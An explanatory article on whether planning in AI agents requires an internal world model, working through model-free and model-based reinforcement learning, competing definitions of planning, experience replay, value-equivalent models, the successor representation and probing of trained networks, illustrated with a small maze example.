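# Does planning require an internal world model?

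## Agents, models and the claim that planning needs a model

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means working out what to do before doing it. A chess program plans when it examines the replies to each of its possible moves, and so does a delivery robot that compares routes on a map. Both use a model, which predicts the outcome of an action without the action being taken, and both pick the action with the best predicted outcome. A common view in reinforcement learning and in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) is that a system plans only if it predicts the consequences of its possible actions with a model of its environment and chooses by those predictions. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) call such models "a foundation for planning, reasoning, and adaptive decision-making".

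The view fits hand-programmed systems. It is harder to apply to neural networks that have no built-in model but do well at tasks that seem to need foresight. Whether such networks simulate consequences matters to arguments about dangerous mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search for options that score high on an objective represented inside them.

### States, actions and rewards

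Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward instead of by examples of correct behaviour. The system is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which is a single number. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one.

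The transition function, P(s' | s, a), gives the probability that the environment's next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. In a dry corridor, a step north leads to the next cell north with probability 1; on an icy floor, the probability might be spread over several cells. Writing it this way assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. The transition function describes the environment, and an agent need not have anything like a copy of it.

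A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. It can be a table with one line per state, a program that searches, or a neural network. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, by a discount γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the very next step is worth 1, a step later it is worth 0.9, and a step after that 0.81. A value function estimates the total discounted reward to expect from a state, or from an action taken in a state. If the agent behaves as well as possible from then on, the value q of an action satisfies

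q(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) · [ r + γ · max q(s', a') ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s', r is the reward for the step, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action available wherever it leads.

In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns the values without estimating P, even though P appears in that equation. It takes an action, observes the resulting state and reward, and moves its estimate part of the way toward what it observed. In a small environment, where the agent can store a separate number for every action in every state, the estimates converge on the right values if it tries every action in every state often enough and shrinks its adjustments suitably over time.

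In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent is given a model or learns one, and uses it to find good actions. *Model-Based RL*, a lecture from McGill University, defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. Some models list every possible next state with its probability. Others produce one next state at a time, sampled according to its probability. These are often easier to build, and the agent can still use them to practice on simulated outcomes.

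### Two routes to a goal

A maze with five places shows the difference. The agent starts at S and the goal is G. Turning left takes it through A to G in two steps, and turning right takes it through B and C to G in three. Reaching G gives a reward of 1, no other move gives a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going left is worth 0.9 because the reward comes on the second step and is discounted once. Going right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 because the reward comes one step later.

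A model-free agent that has run the maze many times has those two numbers stored at S. It goes left because 0.9 is larger. A model-based agent has a list of which place follows which, and a note that the reward is at G. At S it works through the list, gets 0.9 for the left route and 0.81 for the other, and also goes left, so nobody watching from outside could tell the two agents apart.

Now somebody blocks the passage from A to G and tells the model-based agent. The agent changes one entry in its list and works through the list again. It finds that left leads nowhere and right is still worth 0.81, so it turns right on its next run.

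There is no obvious way to tell the other agent about the block. Its 0.9 at S sums up what going left used to bring and doesn't represent the passage from A to G. If a programmer set the stored value of the step from A to G to zero, the 0.9 would not change. So the agent has to relearn by running the maze. Suppose that a run ends without reward when the agent meets the block, and that after each step the agent moves that step's stored value halfway toward the sum of the reward it received and the discounted best value at the place it reached. Its stored values at the start of each run are then as follows.

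| Run | Left at S | Right at S | Step from A to G | Turn taken at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | left |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | left |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.81 | 0.25 | right |

The first failure lowers only the value stored at A. The value of turning left at S falls on the second run, when the agent returns to A, whose stored value is now lower. Here the correction takes only two runs, but in a long corridor it moves back about one place per run, and smaller adjustments make it slower still. Kool et al. (2018) describe the same trade-off in general terms: learning and choosing with stored values takes little computation, but the values must be relearned after a change, whereas a local correction to a model can alter values everywhere at once.

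The comparison overstates the model-based agent's advantage a little, because that agent was told about the block. Otherwise, it would also have walked to A once and turned right only on the second run. A model can also do harm. If a new, shorter passage opened up, an agent that relied on its old list might never try it, because the passage isn't on the list.

### Three claims under one name

"World model" is a loose term. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says it has no precise definition, and the examples in the literature differ a good deal. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network reduces the camera's picture to a position on a floor plan, then uses that position to set the motors. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the term only for an approximation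 of the transition function, because that is what an agent can plan with.

The narrower usage suits the question better. In this sense, a world model is a transition model, exact or approximate, that takes a state and an action and gives the next state or the probabilities of possible next states. A robot's position on a floor plan is only a state representation, because it gives the robot's current location but not where it would be after a left turn.

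Even with the term fixed, people who say that a planning agent needs a world model may be asserting any of these:

- Designers built the agent with a world model, or used one to train it.
- The agent contains information about how its environment works.
- The agent consults predicted consequences when it chooses. It works out what would follow from its possible actions, and the result settles which one it takes.

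The common view is about consulting. The other two statements often stand in for it, and the maze shows why they can't.

Suppose a designer has an accurate model of the maze and lets an agent practise on it for thousands of simulated runs, storing the values it learns. The designer then deletes the model and puts the agent in the real maze. The agent learned its values from a model but has none to consult when it acts, so if someone blocks the passage from A to G, it still walks left.

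Or suppose an agent keeps an accurate map, with the passage marked as closed, but the part that picks the turn uses only the stored values. An engineer could find the closure on the map, yet the agent would still walk into the blocked passage. No sensible person would design an agent this way, but training might produce one, because a network can learn information that helps with one part of its task and not use it in another.

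In the reverse case, an agent's designers give it no model, but training on reward leads it to trace both routes before turning. The agent would then be consulting a world model it acquired in training. Such a model is implicit, as opposed to an explicit model, which designers build in as a separate part.

An agent that consults its own world model must contain one, but an agent can contain a world model, or acquire one in training, and never consult it. Evidence that a network has information about its world is therefore not enough by itself to show that it plans in the sense of the common view.

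Definitions of planning also differ, and some do not mention a model. The McGill lecture defines planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, so planning requires a model by definition. The imaginary practice runs also count as planning under this definition, though the resulting agent just reads off its stored numbers.

### Tolman's maps and Craik's small-scale model

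Psychologists debated this question before they could test it on computers. In a 1929 experiment by Blodgett, one group of rats found food at the end of a maze from the start, while another group first ran the maze for a time without any. The second group seemed to learn little until food appeared, then quickly caught up. An agent that stores only values would have learned only zeros from the unrewarded runs. Edward Tolman took results like this to mean that rats form a "cognitive map" of a maze without reward and use it when they have a reason to get somewhere. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues credit him with the idea that goal-directed behaviour relies on an internal model, and find the same distinction in model-based and model-free algorithms. Whether Tolman meant this is disputed. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps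 in Rats and Men" in the light of later psychology badly distorts it. It is therefore safer to cite Tolman for the cognitive map that later researchers built on than for a theory of planning.

Kenneth Craik gave a more explicit version in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which broke reasoning into three steps: translate events into symbols, derive further symbols from them, and translate those back into events. His favourite comparison was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. Craik defined a model as any physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the outside world "and of its own possible actions" could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best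 of them", and react to situations before they arose. The model-based agent does the same at S, except for the arithmetic.

But Craik's sentence only lists what a model makes possible for an organism that has one. That leaves room for creatures that choose well by other means, and Craik himself allowed that a mind might not work only by modelling. The stronger claim, that choosing well requires a model, needs separate support and has had opponents. According to Richens and colleagues, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from an agent's continual interaction with it, without explicit internal representations.

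### Why trained networks are a hard case

A programmer wrote both maze agents and could point to the line of code that shows what each one consults. A neural network has no such line. It consists of many simple units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations of other units and a set of adjustable weights. Programmers choose the layout of the units and the procedure for adjusting the weights. Training then produces the network's method for getting from a picture of a maze to a left or right turn, and nobody writes that method down.

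For this reason, an agent labelled "model-free" may still contain a model. The label describes only the training, which improves a policy or a value function from experience without building an explicit model. Training on reward favours any computation that leads to reward, whether the network relies on learned reactions or traces possible routes. Richens and colleagues point to mounting evidence that model-free agents learn implicit world models and may even plan, though some of the best-known findings, such as those on networks trained on the board game Othello, concern representations of the current state.

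Behaviour does not settle the question either. Suppose a network has trained on thousands of small mazes, with the layout in view and different passages closed each time. It now sees the two-route maze with the block between A and G, and turns right on the first run. It may have traced both routes, or it may have learned to turn right when a block appears in that part of the picture, much as a table could have a separate line for "passage from A to G closed". The quick right turn distinguished the two hand-written agents, but it cannot distinguish these two explanations.

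Researchers therefore look inside the network, mostly with two tools. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one fact from the network's activations, such as whether the passage from A to G is open. If the probe does well on mazes that were not in its training data, the activations carry that information in a form the probe can use, though the network itself may not use it.

An intervention tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers keep the picture of the maze the same but change the activations, for example from the pattern for an open passage to the pattern for a closed one, and see whether the output changes as predicted. If the network now turns right, its choice depends on that information.

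Even this does not show that the network uses a world model, because a stored rule, "closed on the left, so go right", would respond to the same change. To distinguish such a rule from a simulation, researchers would have to find activity that represents states the agent has not yet reached, such as being at A with no way forward, and show that altering this prediction changes which way the agent turns at S.

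## Definitions of planning that require a model and definitions that do not

Researchers who agreed on whether the maze network has activity of that kind could still disagree about whether it plans, because they define planning differently. Some definitions include a model and others never mention one. The claim that planning needs a world model can therefore be trivially true, plainly false or unresolved, depending on the definition.

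### A model by definition

*Model-Based RL*, the McGill lecture, defines planning as using a model to produce or improve a policy, a definition from a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. The definition covers very different methods. A program can search through possible moves from the present position. It can also pick a state and an action at random, use the model to predict the outcome, and adjust a stored value as if that outcome had really occurred, which is the same adjustment a model-free agent makes after a real step. For Sutton and Barto, learning and planning use mostly the same mechanisms and differ in whether the experience comes from the environment or the model.

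In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues define planning as constructing imagined trajectories or plans with a model, which the agent may have learned or been given by its designers. Their definition describes the process of planning, while Sutton and Barto's describes its result, but both require a model.

Both definitions make a model part of what planning means, so no experiment could find an agent that plans without one, however well the agent chooses its actions. This works in a textbook, where the definition classifies algorithms whose code anyone can read. It causes confusion in arguments about trained networks. One such argument is that a network plans because it solves unfamiliar mazes that call for foresight, that planning requires a model, and that the network therefore contains a world model. The conclusion may be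 true, but it doesn't follow, because the first step uses "plans" to describe what the network achieves and the second uses it to describe how an algorithm works. To show that the network plans under either definition, researchers would first have to find a model inside it and show that the network uses it, which would already establish the conclusion.

### Look-ahead and foresight

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, object that definitions requiring a model emphasise a mechanism, explicit look-ahead, over its effect, foresight. They trained networks without any explicit model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the networks behaved much as planners do. They challenge these definitions with a thought experiment in which a deep network learns from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly.

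Suppose a chess program searches through possible moves and replies. Its owner runs it on millions of positions, records the move it picks in each, and trains a network to produce that move from the position alone. The network picks the same move as the program nearly every time, even in positions it wasn't trained on, but it has no built-in model or search. Should a definition of planning exclude this network?

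There is a good case that a definition of planning should not require a model. By treating the network as a planner, an opponent can correctly predict whether it will give up a bishop now to win a queen four moves later. The network cannot have memorised its answers, because chess has far too many positions. If it agrees with the program on new positions, it must have picked up on features of the board that indicate how the game will go. People also credit one another with planning all the time without having seen the mechanism.

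The argument for excluding the network is that the program did the looking ahead. Its search found out where each move led, and the network was trained on the results. If the rules changed so that pawns could move backwards, the program's search would find moves for the new game as soon as somebody corrected its model, while the network would keep producing good moves for the old game until somebody retrained it. The blocked passage in the two-route maze shows the same difference.

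MuZero, a program that learns a model and searches with it, also trains a rougher version of this network to predict the moves that its search will favour. Hamrick and colleagues built variants of MuZero that searched during training but used only the network to choose moves in tests. They say that methods that use a model only to train a policy are brittle in situations unlike those in training, which supports the case for exclusion. But they also found that searching with a model gave only limited help in unfamiliar situations. A planner adapts to a change only if its model is right about the change, and the example of the corrected chess program assumed a correct model.

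Neither case specifies how the network gets its answers, and it could "emulate" the program in two ways. It may go directly from patterns on the board to a move, or it may have learned to search, so that some of its activity represents the position after one move and further activity represents the position after the reply. If it searches, it has an implicit model and uses it, so it plans by its mechanism as well as its effect. No degree of agreement with the program shows which method the network uses. The thought experiment is therefore a good argument against requiring an explicit model, but a weaker one for ignoring what happens inside the network.

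Guez and colleagues did decide to measure planning from the outside, but they asked for more than good moves. They looked for three properties:

- The agent copes with new situations in a domain that has an enormous number of them. A simple network will struggle to predict the value of every chess position, while a search can work out the value of the one on the board.
- It learns from relatively little data, because the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every position.
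- It does better when it has extra time to think.

The chess network has the first property but probably lacks the second, given its millions of examples. If it always produces its move in the same number of computing steps, it also lacks the third, because it can't use extra time. So even a definition based on effects might exclude the emulator, if it includes some effects typical of deliberation.

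### Prediction without an explicit model

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of the type that Guez and colleagues had introduced. They noted that the network might behave like a planner without planning. They therefore needed a definition of planning that was based on the network's internal workings but did not require an explicit model.

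Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This definition covers decision-time planning, in which an agent works out what to do in its present situation. It excludes background planning, which uses a model, usually during training, to improve a policy or value function that the agent later uses without the model.

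In the two-route maze with the passage from A to G closed, an agent at S would meet the conditions if it formed the plans "left, then on" and "right, then on twice", predicted that the first ends at the block and the second at G, and turned right because of these predictions. An agent that has always gone right might have activity at S that represents the whole route, and might follow it, but it doesn't plan in this sense because it never evaluates the route. The agent with an accurate map and a separate set of habits doesn't plan in this sense either, because its predictions don't influence where it goes.

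Bush and colleagues leave the method open, requiring only that the agent "somehow" predict and evaluate the consequences of its actions. To find out that turning left at S is useless, something in the network still has to predict that it leads to A, a dead end. A process that predicts the next state from a state and an action is a transition model, at least for that state and action. So this definition also requires a model of some kind, even if nobody built one in. The model might be very partial. For example, a Sokoban network could predict where a box will end up under its current plan but make no prediction for most other pushes.

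Whether the habit-driven agent counts as planning depends largely on what counts as a consequence. The value of 0.9 that it stores for turning left is a prediction of discounted reward. If predicting reward were enough, every agent that compares stored values would come close to planning. Bush and colleagues compare their definition with one from neuroscience, by Mattar and Lengyel, in which planning is selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Read loosely, that definition would include the habit-driven agent, since it turns left because left has the larger stored value. To exclude habits, the definition has to require predictions about what will happen, such as where the agent will be, as well as how much reward it will receive.

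### Aiming at a later word

Recent definitions of planning for language models, which write text one word or part of a word at a time, do not require a model of an environment. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions. The language model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must cause it to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a language model that plans in this sense writes "an" because it already has an internal representation of "accountant".

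Hanna and Ameisen define planning in causal terms because a probe can often read a future word from a network's activations even when the network isn't planning. They give the example of a network that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later outputs, but the task doesn't require planning.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) contrast planning with improvising. If the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", a network that plans could choose "rabbit" before starting the second line and steer towards it, while one that improvises could write most of the line before choosing a rhyme. They count it as planning if suppressing the early activity for "rabbit" changes the next word, changes at least one of the words in between, and removes "rabbit" from the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses a weaker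 condition, under which the words in between need only make the target word more likely.

None of these definitions requires the network to consider a second ending or work out what would follow if it wrote something else. In the maze, they would count activity for C as planning if it makes the agent turn right at S and later walk to C, even if the agent had never gone any other way. Under these definitions, a system can plan without a world model, so the necessity claim is false. They help distinguish a network that aims at a word from one that arrives there by accident. The common view is instead about choosing between actions by their predicted results.

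### Replaying old experience

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, call it planning when an algorithm uses extra computation, without extra data, to improve its predictions or behaviour. They keep the word "learning" for updates that depend on new experience. Searching with a model is a common way to spend the extra computation, but it isn't the only one. In experience replay, an agent stores the steps it has taken, each with its state, action, reward and next state. Later it goes over them again and adjusts its values as if each step had just happened. DQN, a well-known program for Atari video games, learns in this way, and researchers usually class it as model-free.

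Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that replaying stored experience can be as good as using a model. Suppose an agent learned a model that perfectly matched every step it had observed, and used it only to simulate actions it had already taken, in the states where it had taken them. The model would generate the same steps that are already in the agent's memory, so the updates would be identical. A less accurate model, used in the same way, should do no better than the memory.

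Sutton and Barto's own example narrows the gap further. *Model-Based RL* includes their Dyna-Q algorithm, which combines learning from real steps with planning. Its model is a table that records the reward and next state that followed each action the last time the agent took it in a given state. When planning, the algorithm looks up only states it has visited and actions it has tried in them, so the table is a replay memory that keeps the latest entry for each state and action.

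Suppose the agent that stores only values has a memory of this kind in the two-route maze. As before, its first run into the block leaves the step from A to G worth 0.5 and going left at S still worth 0.9. But before its second run, the agent replays the step from S to A. That step brought no reward and led to a place now worth 0.5, so the agent moves the value of going left halfway from 0.9 to the discounted value of A, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Going left is then worth 0.675 and going right is worth 0.81, so the agent turns right on its second run. Replaying one step saves it a second walk into the block, and it does as well as a model-based agent that has to discover the block for itself.

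The result is different if the memory keeps everything. Suppose the agent had gone from A to G successfully 99 times. After one failure, it replays all its memories with small adjustments until the values settle near their averages. The step from A to G is then worth about 0.99, left at S is worth about 0.89, and the agent goes left again. It turns right only when failures make up more than a tenth of the attempts in memory, which takes twelve failed runs. The agent without any memory had turned right on its third run, because its large adjustments soon wiped out the effect of its past successes. Replay still resembles a model here, because a transition model estimated by counting the same hundred attempts would also put the chance of getting through at 99 percent and would lead to the same mistake.

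A replay memory resembles a model only for steps the agent has already taken. If there is an untried door between A and G, the memory has no entry for it, so replay cannot reveal that it leads to the goal. A model that had learned how doors work in other places might predict it. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out this limit, and add that ordinary replay is poorly suited to planning forward from the present state, because in a rich environment the agent will seldom have been in exactly that state before. This second problem doesn't arise in the small maze, because the agent has been everywhere in it.

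A model can also help an agent choose what to practise. *Organizing Experience* argues that a model is particularly useful for finding the states that lead into a given state, so that a change in value can spread backwards quickly. In the maze, the useful step to replay was the one from S to A, because the value at A had just fallen, while replaying the step from B to C would have changed nothing.

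Van Hasselt and colleagues also compared replay with learned models. In a small grid world, an agent with replay and a Dyna-Q agent with a neural-network model improved in much the same way as they made more updates per real step. On 26 Atari games, their replay agent needed 70,000 interactions per game to match SimPLe, which had used 102,400 and trained its policy entirely on steps generated by a learned model. By 100,000 interactions, the replay agent's median score across the games was roughly 25 percent higher than SimPLe's, and it did better in 17 of them. It replayed 3.2 million steps, while SimPLe generated 15.2 million. These results support replay as a substitute for a model that generates practice, but they don't show that it can replace a model that an agent searches when choosing an action.

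An agent that uses replay is planning in van Hasselt and colleagues' sense. Whether it has a model depends on whether a record of past steps counts as a model. Either way, it chooses at S by comparing two stored numbers, 0.675 and 0.81, without working out where either turn leads.

### What remains to be tested

The table applies the definitions to four cases: a program that searches with a model when it chooses an action, the maze agent with replay, the chess network that emulates a planner, and the maze agent that uses only stored values. The entries for the chess network cover only what it does when it picks a move, because its training certainly drew on planning. Hanna and Ameisen wrote their definition for text, so their row replaces words with moves.

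| Definition of planning | Tree search | Replay | Emulator network | Stored habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto: a model goes in, a better policy comes out | Yes | Yes, if stored steps count as a model | Only if it uses a model inside | No |
| Hamrick and colleagues: imagining trajectories or plans with a model | Yes | No, it repeats real steps | Only if it uses a model inside | No |
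| Guez and colleagues: three properties of behaviour | Yes | Depends on its behaviour | In part | No, it fails in new situations |
| Bush and colleagues: plans, predicted consequences, influence on action | Yes | No, it evaluates no plans when it chooses | Only if it evaluates plans inside | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen: a later target shapes the steps before it | Yes, if a later position settles the earlier moves | No | Only if a later position it represents shapes its moves | No |
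| van Hasselt and colleagues: extra computation, no extra data | Yes | Yes | No, if its computation is fixed | No |

Most of the entries follow from the definitions and the descriptions of the cases, but several of the emulator's entries depend on facts about the network that its behaviour doesn't reveal.

The necessity claim remains an empirical question when it combines Guez and colleagues' notion of foresight with Bush and colleagues' notion of prediction. The claim is then that any system that shows foresight in new situations must do so by predicting the consequences of its possible actions and choosing based on those predictions. Researchers can test this in one network at a time by looking for the predictions and changing them. A single agent that showed such foresight without simulating any consequences would disprove the claim about all systems.

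## What counts as a world model

Researchers who search a network for predictions have to decide which kinds would count as a world model, because people use the term for several kinds of internal information, some much more useful for planning than others. A good way to compare them is by which questions about an action's consequences each can be used to answer. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise holds that an internal state needs to preserve the answers to the questions someone intends to ask of it, but need not reproduce everything the agent observed.

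### The present state and the next one

A state representation, such as activity in a chess network that indicates a white bishop on c4, describes only the present. It gives the agent a starting point for planning, but not a way to predict what would happen if the bishop moved.

A one-step transition model predicts the result of an action. The agent can feed each prediction back into the model with another action to examine any sequence of steps, including sequences it has never tried. If it also has a model of reward, it can evaluate each sequence. Zidan and colleagues report that in model-based reinforcement learning, "world model" often refers narrowly to a learned transition function together with a reward predictor.

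With enough computing time, an agent can answer almost any question about the future this way. But the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, and errors build up. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts a whole ten-step route correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

A model of uncertain outcomes can take different forms. A lecture at McGill University (2022) uses the example of the sum of two dice. A distribution model lists all eleven possible totals with their probabilities, while a sample model produces a single total, such as nine, so an agent with a sample model has to query it many times and average the results. Machado, in lecture slides on reinforcement learning, also lists expectation models, which give the average outcome. For the dice, the average is seven. If a turn leads to one of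 two rooms with equal probability, however, the average position might be inside the wall between them, and it makes little sense to ask what the agent could do from there.

### Models that are right only about value

A transition model can leave out or get wrong a great deal and still lead to the right choices. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when this happens. They start from a calculation that many planning methods repeat. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. The calculation gives each state s a new number:

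T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s') ]

Here E is the average over the actions a that π might choose in s and over the next states s' that might follow. If an agent repeats the calculation with the same policy, the numbers approach the true values of that policy, whatever v it started from. The model supplies the reward r and the next state s'. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if

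T_π v = T̃_π v for every π and every v in those sets

where T uses one model and T̃ uses the other. The models can disagree about where an action leads, as long as the disagreement never changes these numbers.

Suppose two buildings each have a hall, a red room, a blue room and a goal. The left door of the hall opens into the red room in one building and into the blue room in the other. In both buildings, each room's only exit leads to the goal and brings a reward of 1. A model in which the left door leads to each room with probability one half is wrong about both buildings. But each room has a value of 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9, going left has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in either building and 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = 0.9 in the model. If the model is otherwise accurate, it is value equivalent to both buildings for every policy and for every function that gives the two rooms the same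 number. An agent could plan with it in either building and always choose correctly, without being able to predict which room it would enter.

This does no harm as long as the two rooms have the same value. If the exit from the blue room starts to bring a reward of 1.5, and the agent corrects the rewards in its model, the left door is worth 0.9 in one building and 1.35 in the other, but the agent calculates 1.125 in both. The new value function assigns the two rooms different values, so the model is no longer equivalent to either building.

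Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only rule out models. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment can remain. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, ruling out every other model takes only as many functions as there are states, if the functions are linearly independent and the policies cover every action.

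"The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" recommends value-equivalent models because an agent has limited capacity and shouldn't use it on details that don't affect its choices. In small tasks, including moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible. The advantage was especially large when the models had little capacity. The paper also suggests that the model MuZero learns can be understood in terms of value equivalence.

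A value-equivalent model still takes a state and an action and returns a next state, so an agent can use it to look several steps ahead. The agent can rely on the model to predict how much reward a sequence of actions will bring, but not where the agent will end up or what else will have changed along the way.

### Expected future visits under one policy

An agent can also store where it is likely to go without storing the individual steps. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, gives the expected number of future visits to every state from each starting state under one particular policy. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, contrast it with a model that an agent can run forward. The successor representation stores precomputed answers to certain questions, so it is quick to use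 but accurate only for those questions.

Let P be the table of one-step transition probabilities under the policy. P shows where the agent will be after one step, P² where it will be after two, and so on. The discounted visits therefore add up to

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where I, the identity matrix, counts the agent's present place as one visit. The last step is the matrix version of the rule that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) when x is between −1 and 1. If R lists the reward at each place, the values of all the places are

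V = MR

In words, the agent multiplies its expected visits to each place by the reward there and adds up the results.

In the two-route maze, an agent that always turns left goes from S through A to G, and one that always turns right goes through B and C. These policies differ only at S, so their matrices differ only in the row for S. The table shows both versions of that row. A run ends at G, which gives a reward of 1.

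| Starting from | S | A | B | C | G | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, turning left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| S, turning right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that has tried both turns can keep both rows for S and compare their values, which are 0.81 for left and 0.729 for right. The earlier values were 0.9 and 0.81 because Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next place, while this formula starts at the agent's present place. Left has the higher value under both methods.

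Now suppose someone adds a reward of 0.5 at C. The agent changes one entry in R and multiplies again. Turning right is now worth 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 1 = 1.134, while turning left is still worth 0.81. The agent therefore turns right on its next run. An agent that stores only values would have to go right and find the reward before its value for that turn could rise.

Next, suppose the extra reward is gone and the passage from A to G is closed. R is the same as at the start. The 0.81 for reaching G by turning left combines two steps, and no entry in the table represents the passage alone. If somebody tells the agent about the block and it sets the entry from A to G to zero, the 0.81 doesn't change, so the agent still turns left. It has to relearn by running the maze. With the earlier halfway adjustments, the entry from A to G falls to 0.45 on the first failed run, and the 0.81 falls to 0.6075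 on the second. The agent turns right on its third run, like the agent with stored values.

Anyone with the whole matrix M for a policy can still recover the individual steps from P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, then correct P and calculate a new M. But the agent doesn't do this when it multiplies M by R, so it has information about individual steps that it doesn't use.

Even a change of reward can mislead the agent, because each row depends on the policy the agent followed while learning it. Suppose there is a porch outside S, where the agent can either enter the maze or go to a shed for a reward worth 0.9 after discounting. The agent learned its row for entering the maze when it always turned left at S. After the extra reward appears at C, this row still gives entering the maze a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent chooses the shed, even though entering and turning right would be worth 0.9 × 1.134,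 or about 1.02.

### Testing people with changed rewards and changed routes

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) applies this distinction to Tolman's maze experiments. In some, the reward changed, and in others the experimenter blocked a familiar passage. For Blodgett's rats, the reward changed when food appeared in their maze. Their quick improvement doesn't show that they had a transition model, because a successor representation could also have let them learn where the paths led and use that knowledge once they found food.

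Ida Momennejad, one of Russek's co-authors, and other colleagues ran two experiments on people in 2017 to separate these possibilities. In the first, 58 people each played twenty short games. In each game, they first watched two chains of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and learned which starting picture led to the larger reward. Then they saw each chain again, but only from the middle picture onwards. In some games, the experimenters had swapped the rewards at the ends of the chains. In others, they had swapped the links, so that each middle picture led to the other chain's ending. Either swap made the other starting picture the better one. Nothing changed in the control games. Finally, the players said which starting picture they preferred.

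A player who relied on stored values would keep the old preference after both swaps. A player with a transition model who had noticed the change would adjust equally well to both, and a player with only a successor representation would adjust to the swapped rewards but not to the swapped links. The players changed their preferences after both swaps, but significantly more when the rewards were swapped. They also took longer to answer after the links were swapped. In the control games, their preferences did not shift significantly.

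None of the three pure strategies produces this pattern. The experimenters proposed that people rely partly on a successor representation and partly on working through a transition model, which would also account for the slower answers. Replay is another possible explanation for the partial success with changed links. Russek and colleagues describe agents that update a successor representation by replaying old steps between decisions, which lets them adapt to some changes that the basic version can't handle.

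In the second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of an imaginary castle, and they again adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. One objection is that people may learn new rewards faster than new routes, in which case someone who used only a transition model would show the same difference. To address this, the experimenters added a condition like the porch example. Only the rewards changed, but the change altered the best choice partway along the route. Someone with a transition model would only need to learn the new rewards quickly to choose correctly, while a successor representation would still give the wrong answer at the start. Researchers still consider this objection. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares people's choices with those of several simulated agents, one of which has a transition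 model but learns about rewards three times as fast as about transitions.

### A definition for trained networks

To look for a world model that arose in training, researchers need a definition they can apply to a network's activity. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. They split the network at one of its layers, so that the first part turns the input into internal activity and the rest turns the activity into output. In the case of the robot vacuum cleaner, there are then two ways to get its position on the floor plan. One is to measure it in the room. The other is to take the camera's picture, run it through the first part of the network, and apply a simple readout, such as a linear probe, to the activity. The layer contains a world model in their sense if the two results agree:

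g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the state of the room, α is the camera, f₁ is the first part of the network, g is the readout, and φ is the direct measurement. In practice the readout and the direct measurement will agree only approximately. Both g and φ have to be simple, because a complicated readout might itself compute the position from activity that was little more than a copy of the picture.

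Some trivial cases would still meet this definition, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract the same facts directly from the input. Researchers have found linear maps of world geography in the activity of language models, but these may fail this test because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can extract it from the output. It is "causal" if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way.

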